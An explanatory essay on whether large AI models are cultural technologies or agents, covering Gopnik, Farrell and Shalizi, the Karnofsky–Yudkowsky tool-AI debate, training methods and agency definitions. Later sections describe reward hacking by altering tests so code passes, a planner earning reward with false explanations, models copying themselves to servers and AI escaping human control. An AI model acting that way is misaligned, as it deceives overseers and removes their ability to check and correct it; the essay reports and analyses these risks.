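# AI as a cultural technology or as an agent, and whether serious harm requires strong AI

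## The two questions and the terms they need

A large AI model is a computer system trained on very large bodies of text, images or other data; a language model is the kind that works with text. Scholars disagree about what kind of thing such a model is. One group, which includes the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the political scientist Henry Farrell, classes large models as cultural technologies, meaning technologies that change how people pass on what they know, such as writing, print or a library catalogue. They also compare large models to social technologies, meaning arrangements that coordinate many people by processing information, such as a market or a bureaucracy. Others hold that large models are, or soon will be, agents, meaning systems that select actions to reach goals. A related disagreement is about how capable or independent an AI system must be to do serious harm.

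Both disagreements appear in the public debate that *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) describes. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, companies use AI to speed up AI research until superhuman systems begin to escape human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and think it very unlikely to transform the human condition. Farrell sides with neither. He thinks people have lived for two centuries among vast, indifferent systems that process information, namely markets and bureaucracies, and that large models are a new one.

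The dispute goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a very capable AI could remain a mere tool. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made his case in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Gopnik compared large language models to print and libraries in a talk, *Large Language Models as a Cultural Technology* (2022), and an essay, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* (2022). In March 2025, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues set out the view jointly in a *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* called it a "category error" to see large models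 as self-motivated agents in the making. Karnofsky had used the same phrase in 2012 about describing a tool program as "wanting" something.

### The question of kind and the question of harm

The question of kind is whether AI is a cultural technology or an agent. The question of harm is what AI must be able to do before it causes serious damage. Answering one does not answer the other, although people often assume it does. A model is not necessarily safe because it is only a sort of library, or dangerous because it is an agent.

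Farrell and colleagues treat the effects of large models as a "separate question" from what the models are. Steam and electricity changed culture without being cultural technologies, while a new cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have limited effects. If anything, they think, the comparison with print, markets and bureaucracies suggests that large models could have a greater impact, because those technologies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gopnik gives the example of cheap printing, which helped Benjamin Franklin spread democratic ideas but also produced a great deal of libel and contributed to the worst of the French Revolution.

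An agent, on the other hand, may be able to affect very little. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, picks its moves without human guidance, with the single goal of winning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems on several scales that start at 0. They give AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy but only a 1 for efficacy, their word for how far a system can affect its surroundings, which for AlphaGo are a simulated board.

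Even if only a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, that AI might do nothing except answer questions. In 2012, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much safer such a system would be. Karnofsky described two programs that both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then shows the user the result, as Google Maps shows a route, while the agent carries out the action. He thought that even a very general AI would be far safer as a tool. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought a capable enough system could be dangerous without any power to act. If a planner can solve problems that humans can't, he argued, people won't be able to check its answers. He imagined it producing a DNA sequence that supposedly yields a cure for cancer, when nobody can verify how the protein folds. If the designers then reward explanations that users find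 clear, or that lead users to a good result, the program may find explanations that earn the reward in unintended ways, including false explanations.

An answer about harm also doesn't settle what a language model is. Even if a crude formula can wrong thousands of welfare claimants, a language model could still be either a cultural technology or an agent. The two questions are connected in one way, because agency affects how harm happens and who can stop it. When a system carries out its own plans, people lose the chance to refuse to carry them out.

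### From text prediction to an agentic system

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives stretches of human-written text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares this prediction with the token the author wrote. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process for billions of other predictions. In Farrell and Shalizi's terms, the result is a coarse-graining of the training text, meaning a simplified representation that discards detail nobody can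 recover from it. Prices and census categories are also coarse-grainings.

After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) describe the steps that usually follow in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*. Developers train the network further on prompts paired with good answers, then use human ratings. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to predict what people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Farrell and colleagues put the number of human raters in the tens of thousands.

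More recent training adds tasks with checkable results. Developers give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming job with a suite of tests, and let it make many attempts. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that succeeded. This matters to whether AI is a cultural technology or an agent, because prediction and ratings train a model to produce what people have written or liked, whereas checkable tasks train it to produce whatever works, even if no person ever wrote the solution down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 gains in capability had come increasingly from training after the prediction stage and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas most earlier gains had come from larger models and more data.

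The result is a system that takes in text and puts out text. To make it agentic, developers write another program around it. That program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor and a command line. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and passes all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the program reaches a set limit. A coding agent fixing a bug will open files, run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again, possibly for hours, while a person rarely or never checks on it.

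A model can become more or less agentic without any change to its weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that how agentic a given model is "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. They grade ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, at 2 for both autonomy and efficacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 3 for both. These are two different models, both now old, so the comparison illustrates the effect of tools but doesn't isolate it.

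In Karnofsky's terms, the loop replaces display with execution. People can make this change gradually. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), described it as ordinary practice to write something that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, to let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this safely by making many mistakes, and was still surprised by some results.

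### Capability and agency

Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can perform, regardless of what people use it for. Agency is the extent to which a system selects actions to achieve a goal. Software exists with every combination of high or low capability and high or low agency.

| | Little or no agency | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A rule that calculates a welfare benefit | A self-spreading computer worm |
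| **High capability** | A chatbot that only answers | A coding agent |

The benefit rule is a formula that calculates a payment from income and household size. A worm can do little more than find a computer with a known flaw, copy itself there and start again, but nobody has to approve the copies. Many ordinary engineered systems also act without approval for each step. Yudkowsky mentioned a car's stability control and trading programs that execute orders within microseconds. The chatbot may handle hard questions in law or medicine, but then it stops until someone types again. The coding agent may run on the same model as the chatbot.

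Whether the worm belongs in the right-hand column depends on the definition of "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it, which includes the worm and arguably a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The worm does not meet this definition, because its author specifies all of its behaviour. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a minimum requirement and, above it, five scales, including autonomy, goal complexity and coherence over time. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent must have beliefs,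 desires and intentions. The table's columns are best read as less and more agentic.

"Weak" and "non-agentic" are therefore different claims that need different evidence. A weak system is an automated system of low general capability, such as a fixed rule, a risk score or a recommendation feed. A worm that shuts down a hospital is evidence that serious harm does not require much capability, but it does not show whether harm requires a system that acts by itself. If a chatbot talks someone into a ruinous decision, that is evidence that harm can occur without agency, though not about how much capability is needed. The benefit rule, if it does serious harm, is evidence for both claims.

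The table leaves out two more properties because they depend on the people around a system. Deployment covers where people use the system, how many of them use it, and for what. Delegated authority is the power they give its output to take effect without a separate human judgement. A benefit formula in an analyst's spreadsheet harms nobody. If a ministry lets the same formula stop payments to a million households without a clerk reviewing the cases, its errors leave some of them unable to pay rent, even though the formula is no more capable and no more of an agent than before.

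### A scale of harm

Serious harm means harm that is widespread, severe or hard to reverse. An argument that holds for wrongly stopped payments may not hold for human extinction, so answering the question about harm requires a scale with at least four levels.

The lowest level is mass injustice, in which an authority or a company wrongs large numbers of people in the same way, such as by cutting off their money or accusing them of fraud, while the society around them keeps working. The next level is the failure of an institution that others depend on. Farrell and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was growing. The level above that is catastrophe, which means death or destruction on a vast scale. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics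 in Maoist China systematically exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

A coarse-graining that powerful people mistook for reality played a large part in the famine, which did not involve AI. But the famine also required a state able to seize grain across a whole country. It is therefore good evidence that a bad number can contribute to a catastrophe, but not that a weak system could cause one unaided.

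The highest level of harm is extinction, and a permanent loss of human control is close to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Its vocabulary for lesser harms includes "systemic risks", which it defines as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI. This definition excludes a simple formula whose errors spread through an entire welfare system. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which also excludes the formula.

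## The case that large AI models are cultural technologies

In *Stone Soup AI*, an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Gopnik rejects the idea that large models are individual agents like people. The title refers to a folktale in which travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and villagers gradually make it rich by adding carrots, onions and chicken. In a talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported, she offered this story as a replacement for the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes human control. She thinks much of the discussion about superintelligent AI retells the golem story. In her analogy, the ingredients that give a large model its power are the writing of millions of people and the work of those who label data, refine prompts and give feedback.

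### Transmission and discovery

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) make the psychological argument for this view in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They distinguish transmission, which passes a belief or skill from one person to another whether or not the belief is true, from truth-seeking, which finds out something new by working back from data to whatever in the world produced them. For example, vision recovers solid objects from patterns of light, and scientists infer causes from what they observe. New evidence can overturn conclusions reached this way.

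Transmission can get in the way of truth-seeking. Children and adults often copy every step of a complicated procedure, including steps that do nothing. This "overimitation" preserves difficult skills, but someone who copies without understanding has no reason to drop a useless step when circumstances change. Children also experiment constantly. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over, though much of this doesn't help him eat it. She thinks scientists explore this way more often than they admit in their grant applications.

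Yiu and colleagues argue that language models are trained to produce text resembling what people have written, and that no part of this training is aimed at finding the truth or compares the output with the world. They therefore object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the model otherwise distinguishes true from false.

Proponents of this view accept that models produce new text. A Wikipedia entry also contains text that none of its editors would have written alone, and anyone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. They call this interpolation, meaning generalisation within what people already know. Innovation requires extrapolation to what people have neither observed nor described. A single impressive answer cannot show whether a model interpolated or extrapolated, just as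 a correct exam answer may come from understanding or from memory. To tell them apart, researchers need problems whose solution is not already in the text. The method can also produce results that favour the models. Their grammar is accurate, which suggests that a learner can pick up much of syntax from patterns in language alone.

### The tool and blicket experiments

In the tool experiment, Yiu and colleagues described a goal and took away the usual tool. For example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot is the right choice because it has a round base to trace, although it looks nothing like a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help here, and the stove is irrelevant. In a separate part of the experiment, participants saw the same objects and chose the one that went best with the compass.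 The expected answer there was the ruler.

The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, who watched animations of each scene, and 30 adults. (A conference abstract on the task, *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, gives 40 adults.) Five language models received the same descriptions as text. The researchers tried all six orders of the options and averaged the scores, because the order could change a model's answer.

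| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse at solving the problem than at matching objects. Random guessing among three objects would succeed a third of the time, so text-davinci-003, which had the lowest score at 9%, was not guessing randomly. It kept choosing objects such as the ruler. GPT-4, however, came within ten points of the children, with standard errors of about four points for the model and three for the children, so the experiment barely separates them. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 did better than the other models because of training on images or because of human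 feedback.

The causal-learning experiments use a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The machine and the word are both made up, so common knowledge doesn't help. Some detectors need only one blicket to turn on, while others need two at once. Assuming that a detector is one kind or the other is an "overhypothesis", a general belief that narrows the specific guesses worth testing.

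Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, gave an on-screen version to 85 children aged 4 and 5 at a science museum. The children watched a demonstration of two detectors and could then spend as long as they liked with a third detector and three new objects. The demonstration revealed both possible rules to about half of them and was ambiguous for the rest. On average, the children lit the detector within 25 seconds and kept experimenting for another two or three minutes. Among those who had seen both rules, 71% produced enough evidence to work out which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. In every condition, the children were more likely to apply the name "blicket" to real blickets than to other objects, but they made mistakes.

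In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues described the task in words to two language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The prompt included all the trials the models needed, so they did not have to explore. When the prompt also gave both rules, the models picked the right rule in five of six tests, although GPT-3 named too many objects as blickets, including some from other detectors. When the prompt left the rules ambiguous, only one answer in six identified the blickets exactly.

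Yiu and colleagues concluded from this work, and from trials with ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, that language models did not produce the correct overhypotheses. The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM are more mixed, and they are based on a dozen answers. The children have no comparable score because the researchers did not ask them to choose between the two rules.

It is also unclear whether the models failed because they lacked contact with the world. Kosoy and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by acting on a simulated detector and receiving rewards. These programs could act and observe for up to three million steps, yet they did badly on arrangements left out of their training. Another problem is that published tests become training text, and some models cited the team's own blicket papers as the source of their answers. These results all come from models of 2022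 and 2023, and researchers have since given the task to language-model agents, as in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026).

### A probability model of text

The statistician Cosma Shalizi reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of training in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of symbols by multiplying together the probability of each symbol given the ones before it:

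P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Lowering the logarithmic penalty makes the training text more probable under the model. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that 70% of letters beginning "Dear" continue with "Sir" and 30% with "Madam". Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average penalty of 0.61, while equal probabilities give 0.69 and an overconfident 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.76. Training therefore pushes the model towards the habits of the people who wrote the text, and towards true statements only to the extent that those people tended to write them.

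In this account, a model's reply to a prompt is a sample from the text that would be likely to follow it. Most prompts have never occurred before, so there is no record of what came next. The model handles this by smoothing, which means treating different-looking contexts as similar and pooling what followed them. Smoothing lets the model reply sensibly to new questions, but it also determines which differences between contexts the model ignores.

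Suppose someone asks a model for a letter applying for a job as a hotel night manager. The training text may contain no such letter, but it will contain letters from hotel receptionists, shop managers and nurses on night shifts, along with handbooks on applying for jobs. The reply combines their openings, ways of describing experience and closing lines. Farrell and colleagues say the applicant has a relationship, through the model, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Researchers with access to the model and its training text can use a technique called influence functions to estimate which documents contributed most to a given reply.

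Shalizi argues that telling a model to act as an agent only changes the text that its output is conditioned on, so the model produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even goals in the sense that a thermostat has one. In his view, they have learned the formulas, templates and stereotypes that make up much of any tradition. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, for whom intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is the common stock of conventions, such as the alphabet, that intelligent people leave behind. Shalizi holds that large models supply intellect, and he thinks worrying that they will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue going feral.

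Shalizi's description best fits the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. He acknowledges in a footnote that training on human feedback is meant, to some extent, to produce a different distribution of text from the one in the training data. Training on tasks with checkable answers moves a model even further from that data.

### Prices, census categories and grades of grain

A library lends out documents, whereas a large model produces new material from the documents it was trained on. It can turn a simple argument into flowery metaphors or condense ornate prose into plain language. This is why Farrell and colleagues also compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information as well as store it.

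Farrell and Shalizi develop the comparison in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They draw on Herbert Simon, a political scientist and AI pioneer, who thought that people can't process enough information to find the best solution to most problems, so they settle for one that is good enough and rely on institutions to direct their attention. Institutions do this with coarse-grainings, which are summaries that leave out detail. Even macaques have one, a rough record of which monkey would beat which. The troop maintains it by exchanging signals of submission, so no monkey has to remember every fight.

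The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices are a coarse-graining of the economy. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can decide to use less without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a rail strike. The price omits the cause, and it may also omit costs that fall on other people, such as the damage from carbon emissions, unless a government adds them through a tax.

A census does something similar for officials. It sorts people into a few categories so that a ministry can count and plan for people it will never meet, but it leaves out whatever doesn't fit those categories. The anthropologist James Scott showed that these simplifications can also change the society they describe, because governments reorganise people to fit the categories, and people sometimes resist.

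Farrell and Shalizi use the historian William Cronon's account of the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade to show how a coarse-graining creates winners and losers. A national market needed a few broad grades so that buyers could tell good grain from bad without inspecting it. All honest traders benefited from knowing what they were buying and selling, but the owners of grain elevators, who bought and stored the farmers' crops, benefited more because they could mix grain from different grades.

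Suppose the upper grade starts at 60 on a 100-point quality scale. An elevator owner pays one farmer the upper price for a load that scores 70 and another farmer the lower price for an equal load that scores 55. The mixture scores 62.5, and the owner sells all of it at the upper price. The second farmer receives none of the difference. Many farmers felt that the elevators were stealing from them, but they struggled to organise against a system that seemed technical and was hard to explain.

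Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar grievances. Some of the categories inside a language model may not correspond to any human concept. People may know that an AI system is doing something to them that they don't like and, like the farmers, struggle to say what it is.

### Rare and novel cases

The statistical account also gives a reason to expect some people to do worse than others. Training improves a model's average performance, which depends mostly on common cases. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 cases are common and 10 are rare. An adjustment that lowers the penalty by 0.01 for each common case and raises it by 0.5 for each rare one reduces the total by 4.9. Training will favour this adjustment, even though the penalty rises fifty times as much for each rare case as it falls for each common one.

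Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect models to work poorly for small groups, people whose writing is scarce in the training text, and anyone with a truly new problem. They add that a model may give no sign that it is dealing with such a case. They cite the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that a public official can use an unusual case to rethink what a policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with high confidence.

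The political scientist Daniel Berliner has raised the same concern about public comments on government proposals. Language models are good at sorting thousands of comments into broad themes. But officials invite comments partly to learn of problems that nobody in government had thought of, and such a problem may appear in only one comment. If officials read only a summary of the themes, they will probably miss it.

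Farrell and colleagues think this tendency could make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. They also think that having models with different perspectives debate one another might help. The argument implies that models will do worse on rare cases than on common ones, but not how badly they will do on the rare ones. A better model could improve on both, and for someone with an unusual illness, the accuracy of the answer matters more than how it compares with answers about common illnesses.

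### Why the view makes AI more important

Farrell and Shalizi see the comparison between AI and older institutions as a reason to take AI more seriously, although calling it a sort of library can sound dismissive. Production on the scale of the Industrial Revolution depended on new ways of organising people as well as on steam and electricity. Bureaucratic methods made large organisations possible, markets connected buyers and sellers who knew little about each other, and print helped create national publics. These institutions let millions of strangers act together, but they also replaced older and more intimate forms of social life, often with little regard for the people in them. In *On Shoggothim*, Shalizi (2023) called language models recent and still minor members of this family of "monsters".

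*AI as Social Technology* uses government as its main example. Files in a Nebraska field office may have valuable implications only when combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. Language models can bring these sources together, which could help a state serve its citizens or watch them. They can also translate between the branches of the US armed forces, whose vocabularies differ so much that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise terms.

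Farrell and Shalizi don't expect these uses simply to strengthen whoever is in charge. Senior officials in China have judged provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth, and the administrators have learned to manipulate the figures. If the centre turns to reports from a language model instead, local officials can manipulate those too, by ordering their staff to write the documents that the model will summarise.

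They reject the idea that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly every task, would end such conflicts. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era US agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. No common unit measures both aims. A computer can find the best policy only after someone decides how much each aim counts, and that decision is political.

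Technologies for handling information have remade societies before, but that doesn't show that large AI models will. Farrell and colleagues admit that nobody knows yet whether the effects will match those of print, markets or bureaucracies. They also compare large models mostly with technologies that turned out to matter a great deal, which makes a large effect look more likely than it would if they had included more technologies that mattered less.

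### What the authors concede about agents

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not be an agent that perceives a changing world, revises its models of it and forms new goals, since human brains do this. They note that some systems, in robotics for example, attempt it. In March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from human abilities, and they denied that making large models bigger would close the gap.

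Gopnik has said that an AI system would change her mind if it explored the external world by itself and changed what it thought because of what it found. She compares this to the intelligence of a two-year-old. She was still arguing her case in July 2026, when *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) added a story about a digital child to those of the golem and the stone soup.

This concession makes the view partly a claim about which systems exist, so new systems could refute it. Agentic systems, which act and respond to the results, are a hard case. By Shalizi's argument about prompts, they would belong in the same category as the card catalogue. Under Gopnik's test, it would matter whether they explore on their own and revise what they have learned.

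### Four versions of the view

People who call language models cultural technologies disagree about what culture is. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* distinguishes four perspectives. He places himself in one of them, "Gopnikism", a name that Shalizi believes he coined in late 2022 or early 2023. Gopnikists treat culture mainly as a store of useful knowledge about the world, which people gain by experiment and then pass on. They ask which parts of this knowledge a model preserves or distorts.

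Interactionists, such as the anthropologist Dan Sperber, are more interested in how people interpret what they read and hear. Ideas spread when they suit the human mind, and stories change in the retelling until they suit it. The anthropologist Scott Atran attributes belief in gods partly to people's readiness to see an agent behind any event that resembles the work of one. Chatbots trigger the same reaction. Interactionists disagree about how worrying this is. Some point out that people are good at finding flaws in others' arguments. Others fear that people will still miss a model's mistakes. A model tends to produce the most likely-sounding statement, which can seem more plausible than the truth.

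Structuralists treat language as a system whose most important properties don't depend on the world it describes or on what speakers intend. In *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby argues that language models capture this system and generate culture without any intention behind it. Gopnik regards a model's lack of contact with the world as its main limitation, but Weatherby thinks this lack is what makes a model worth studying. Ted Underwood, who starts from a similar position to Weatherby's, hopes that people will use models to map and edit genres and habits of thought, much as they used writing to step back from speech and revise it.

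The fourth perspective, role play, comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object before answering questions about it, whereas a language model starts with many possible objects, rules some out with each answer, and at the end produces one that fits. It arrives at a character in a conversation in the same way. Science fiction is full of machines that attack people to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt will lead a model to play one, but there is no true self behind the role. Shanahan, however, does not draw a sharp line between agents and other things. If systems like these come to act in the world with apparent purpose, he expects the difference between playing an agent and being one to become harder to tell.

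## The case that AI should be understood as an agent

People who regard AI as an agent can accept much of what Gopnik and Shalizi say about models that have only learned to predict text. They put more weight on the later steps, in which companies train the model on the results of its actions, connect it to tools and let it work alone. In their view, the resulting system selects actions to reach goals, and treating it as an agent is the best way to predict what it will do. Many of them also argue that very capable agents could escape human control.

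### Three accounts of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive account of agency in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

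A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. Anyone who knows that its switch closes at 19 degrees can predict its behaviour just as well without saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Attributing beliefs and wants is more useful for a recommendation feed. A user who assumes that the feed wants to keep people watching can predict that lingering on one cookery video will bring up more of them. For a coding agent, such attributions are close to indispensable. Someone who assumes that the agent wants the tests to pass can predict that it will respond to an error by trying another fix, which nobody could work out from its billions of weights.

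*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks as if it were trying to stop the water, but it fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts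 choosing left is an agent, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right is not, even though it did equally well before the change.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because a different environment would have produced different behaviour, but the finished program generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

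The causal test can detect influence that the designers of a recommendation feed thought they had removed. Some researchers worry that feeds push people towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the feed for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. But developers usually build that model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the model and then the feed's choices. Under the causal test, the feed is therefore still influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

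Coding agents also run on fixed weights, but they can still adapt in the way the definition requires because they read the result of each action. If the command that used to run the tests now deletes them, an agent that sees this happen, or reads a warning about it, can stop using the command. An experimenter could check whether a particular product does this reliably.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. To illustrate, they compare a search engine, which leaves the user to choose and read the papers for a literature review, with a system that needs only the topic. They did not rate the three systems discussed here, but their definitions suggest roughly these ratings:

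| | Thermostat | Recommendation feed | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underspecification:** people give the goal but not the method | Low | High | High |
| **Directness of impact:** actions take effect without human intervention | High | High, for what appears on the screen | High, unless a person approves each step |
| **Goal-directedness:** the system acts as if pursuing a measurable objective | Some | High | High |
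| **Long-term planning:** decisions depend on one another over time | None | Depends on its training | High |

The feed's rating for planning depends on whether its developers trained it to get the next click or to keep people returning for months. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed feeds trained by reinforcement learning, a method suited to the longer aim. On this account, a weak system such as a feed can have a good deal of agency without being generally intelligent.

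*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, uses the same four characteristics because no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. Only 19.4% of the systems it covers had a published formal safety policy.

### Imitation and reward

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that current training methods can produce agency that nobody intended. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, examine two methods, imitation and reinforcement learning. In standard notation, their objectives are:

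**Imitation:** maximise the average of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over text that people wrote.

**Reward:** maximise the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … over attempts that the model makes.

The first is the pretraining objective, where xₜ is the token the human author wrote next. In the second, r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

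Suppose that 90% of programmers respond to a certain bug with fix A, which passes the tests 60% of the time, and 10% use fix B, which always passes. A model trained to imitate them will learn to write A 90% of the time. Its code will pass 64% of the time, but its training doesn't take passing into account. If training instead rewards the model for passing, the model will learn to write B every time.

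Option C is to alter the tests so that they pass whatever the code does. Few programmers do this, so a model trained to imitate them gives C a very low probability. If the model is instead rewarded when the tests pass, C gets the same reward as B, and if the model happens to try C, training will make it more likely to repeat it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a corporation that makes money by finding loopholes in the law.

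Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal. By this definition, a classifier that only fits its data has no goal, but one whose training counts errors on one category twice as heavily has a preference. A model trained only to predict human text has no goal either. On this point they agree with the view that large models are cultural technologies. They disagree with it about the later stages of training, and about programs that put a goal into the prompt and carry out whatever the model writes.

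Some who see AI as an agent also think that a model can acquire goals indirectly, through imitation. People wrote the training text while pursuing aims such as staying alive and gaining influence, and a prompt can lead a model to write as such a person would. Shalizi would say the model is reproducing a familiar kind of text. Whether it has a goal or is only reproducing text matters less once a program turns its output into commands. If a model copies itself to another server, the copy exists whether the model was pursuing a goal or imitating science fiction.

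In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio lists "agentic training" as a third use of reinforcement learning, alongside training on human ratings and on checkable problems. Agentic training rewards a model for completing tasks with software tools or by dealing with people. Rewards adjust the model's weights only during training, but afterwards the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming.

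### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2012, Karnofsky assumed that developers could choose to build tools instead of agents. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would work against this choice. Requiring a person to approve every step makes a system slower and more expensive. An agent can also become more intelligent than a tool, because choosing which data to collect, selecting which calculation to run and deciding when to stop are actions that a system can learn to do well.

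Human approval takes up a larger share of a job's time as machines get faster. Suppose a job has 60 steps, and each step takes a machine one minute to do and a person four minutes to check. The job takes five hours with checking and one hour without it. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes six minutes without checking but still more than four hours with it, so only people who stop checking get the full tenfold speedup.

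Chan and colleagues add that telling a system what to achieve, but not how, lets it find methods that people would have missed. They cite a game against the champion Lee Sedol in which AlphaGo's move 37 looked confusing at the time. Armed forces have a similar incentive to let weapons act on their own, since a country whose weapons wait for human decisions may fear a rival with autonomous ones.

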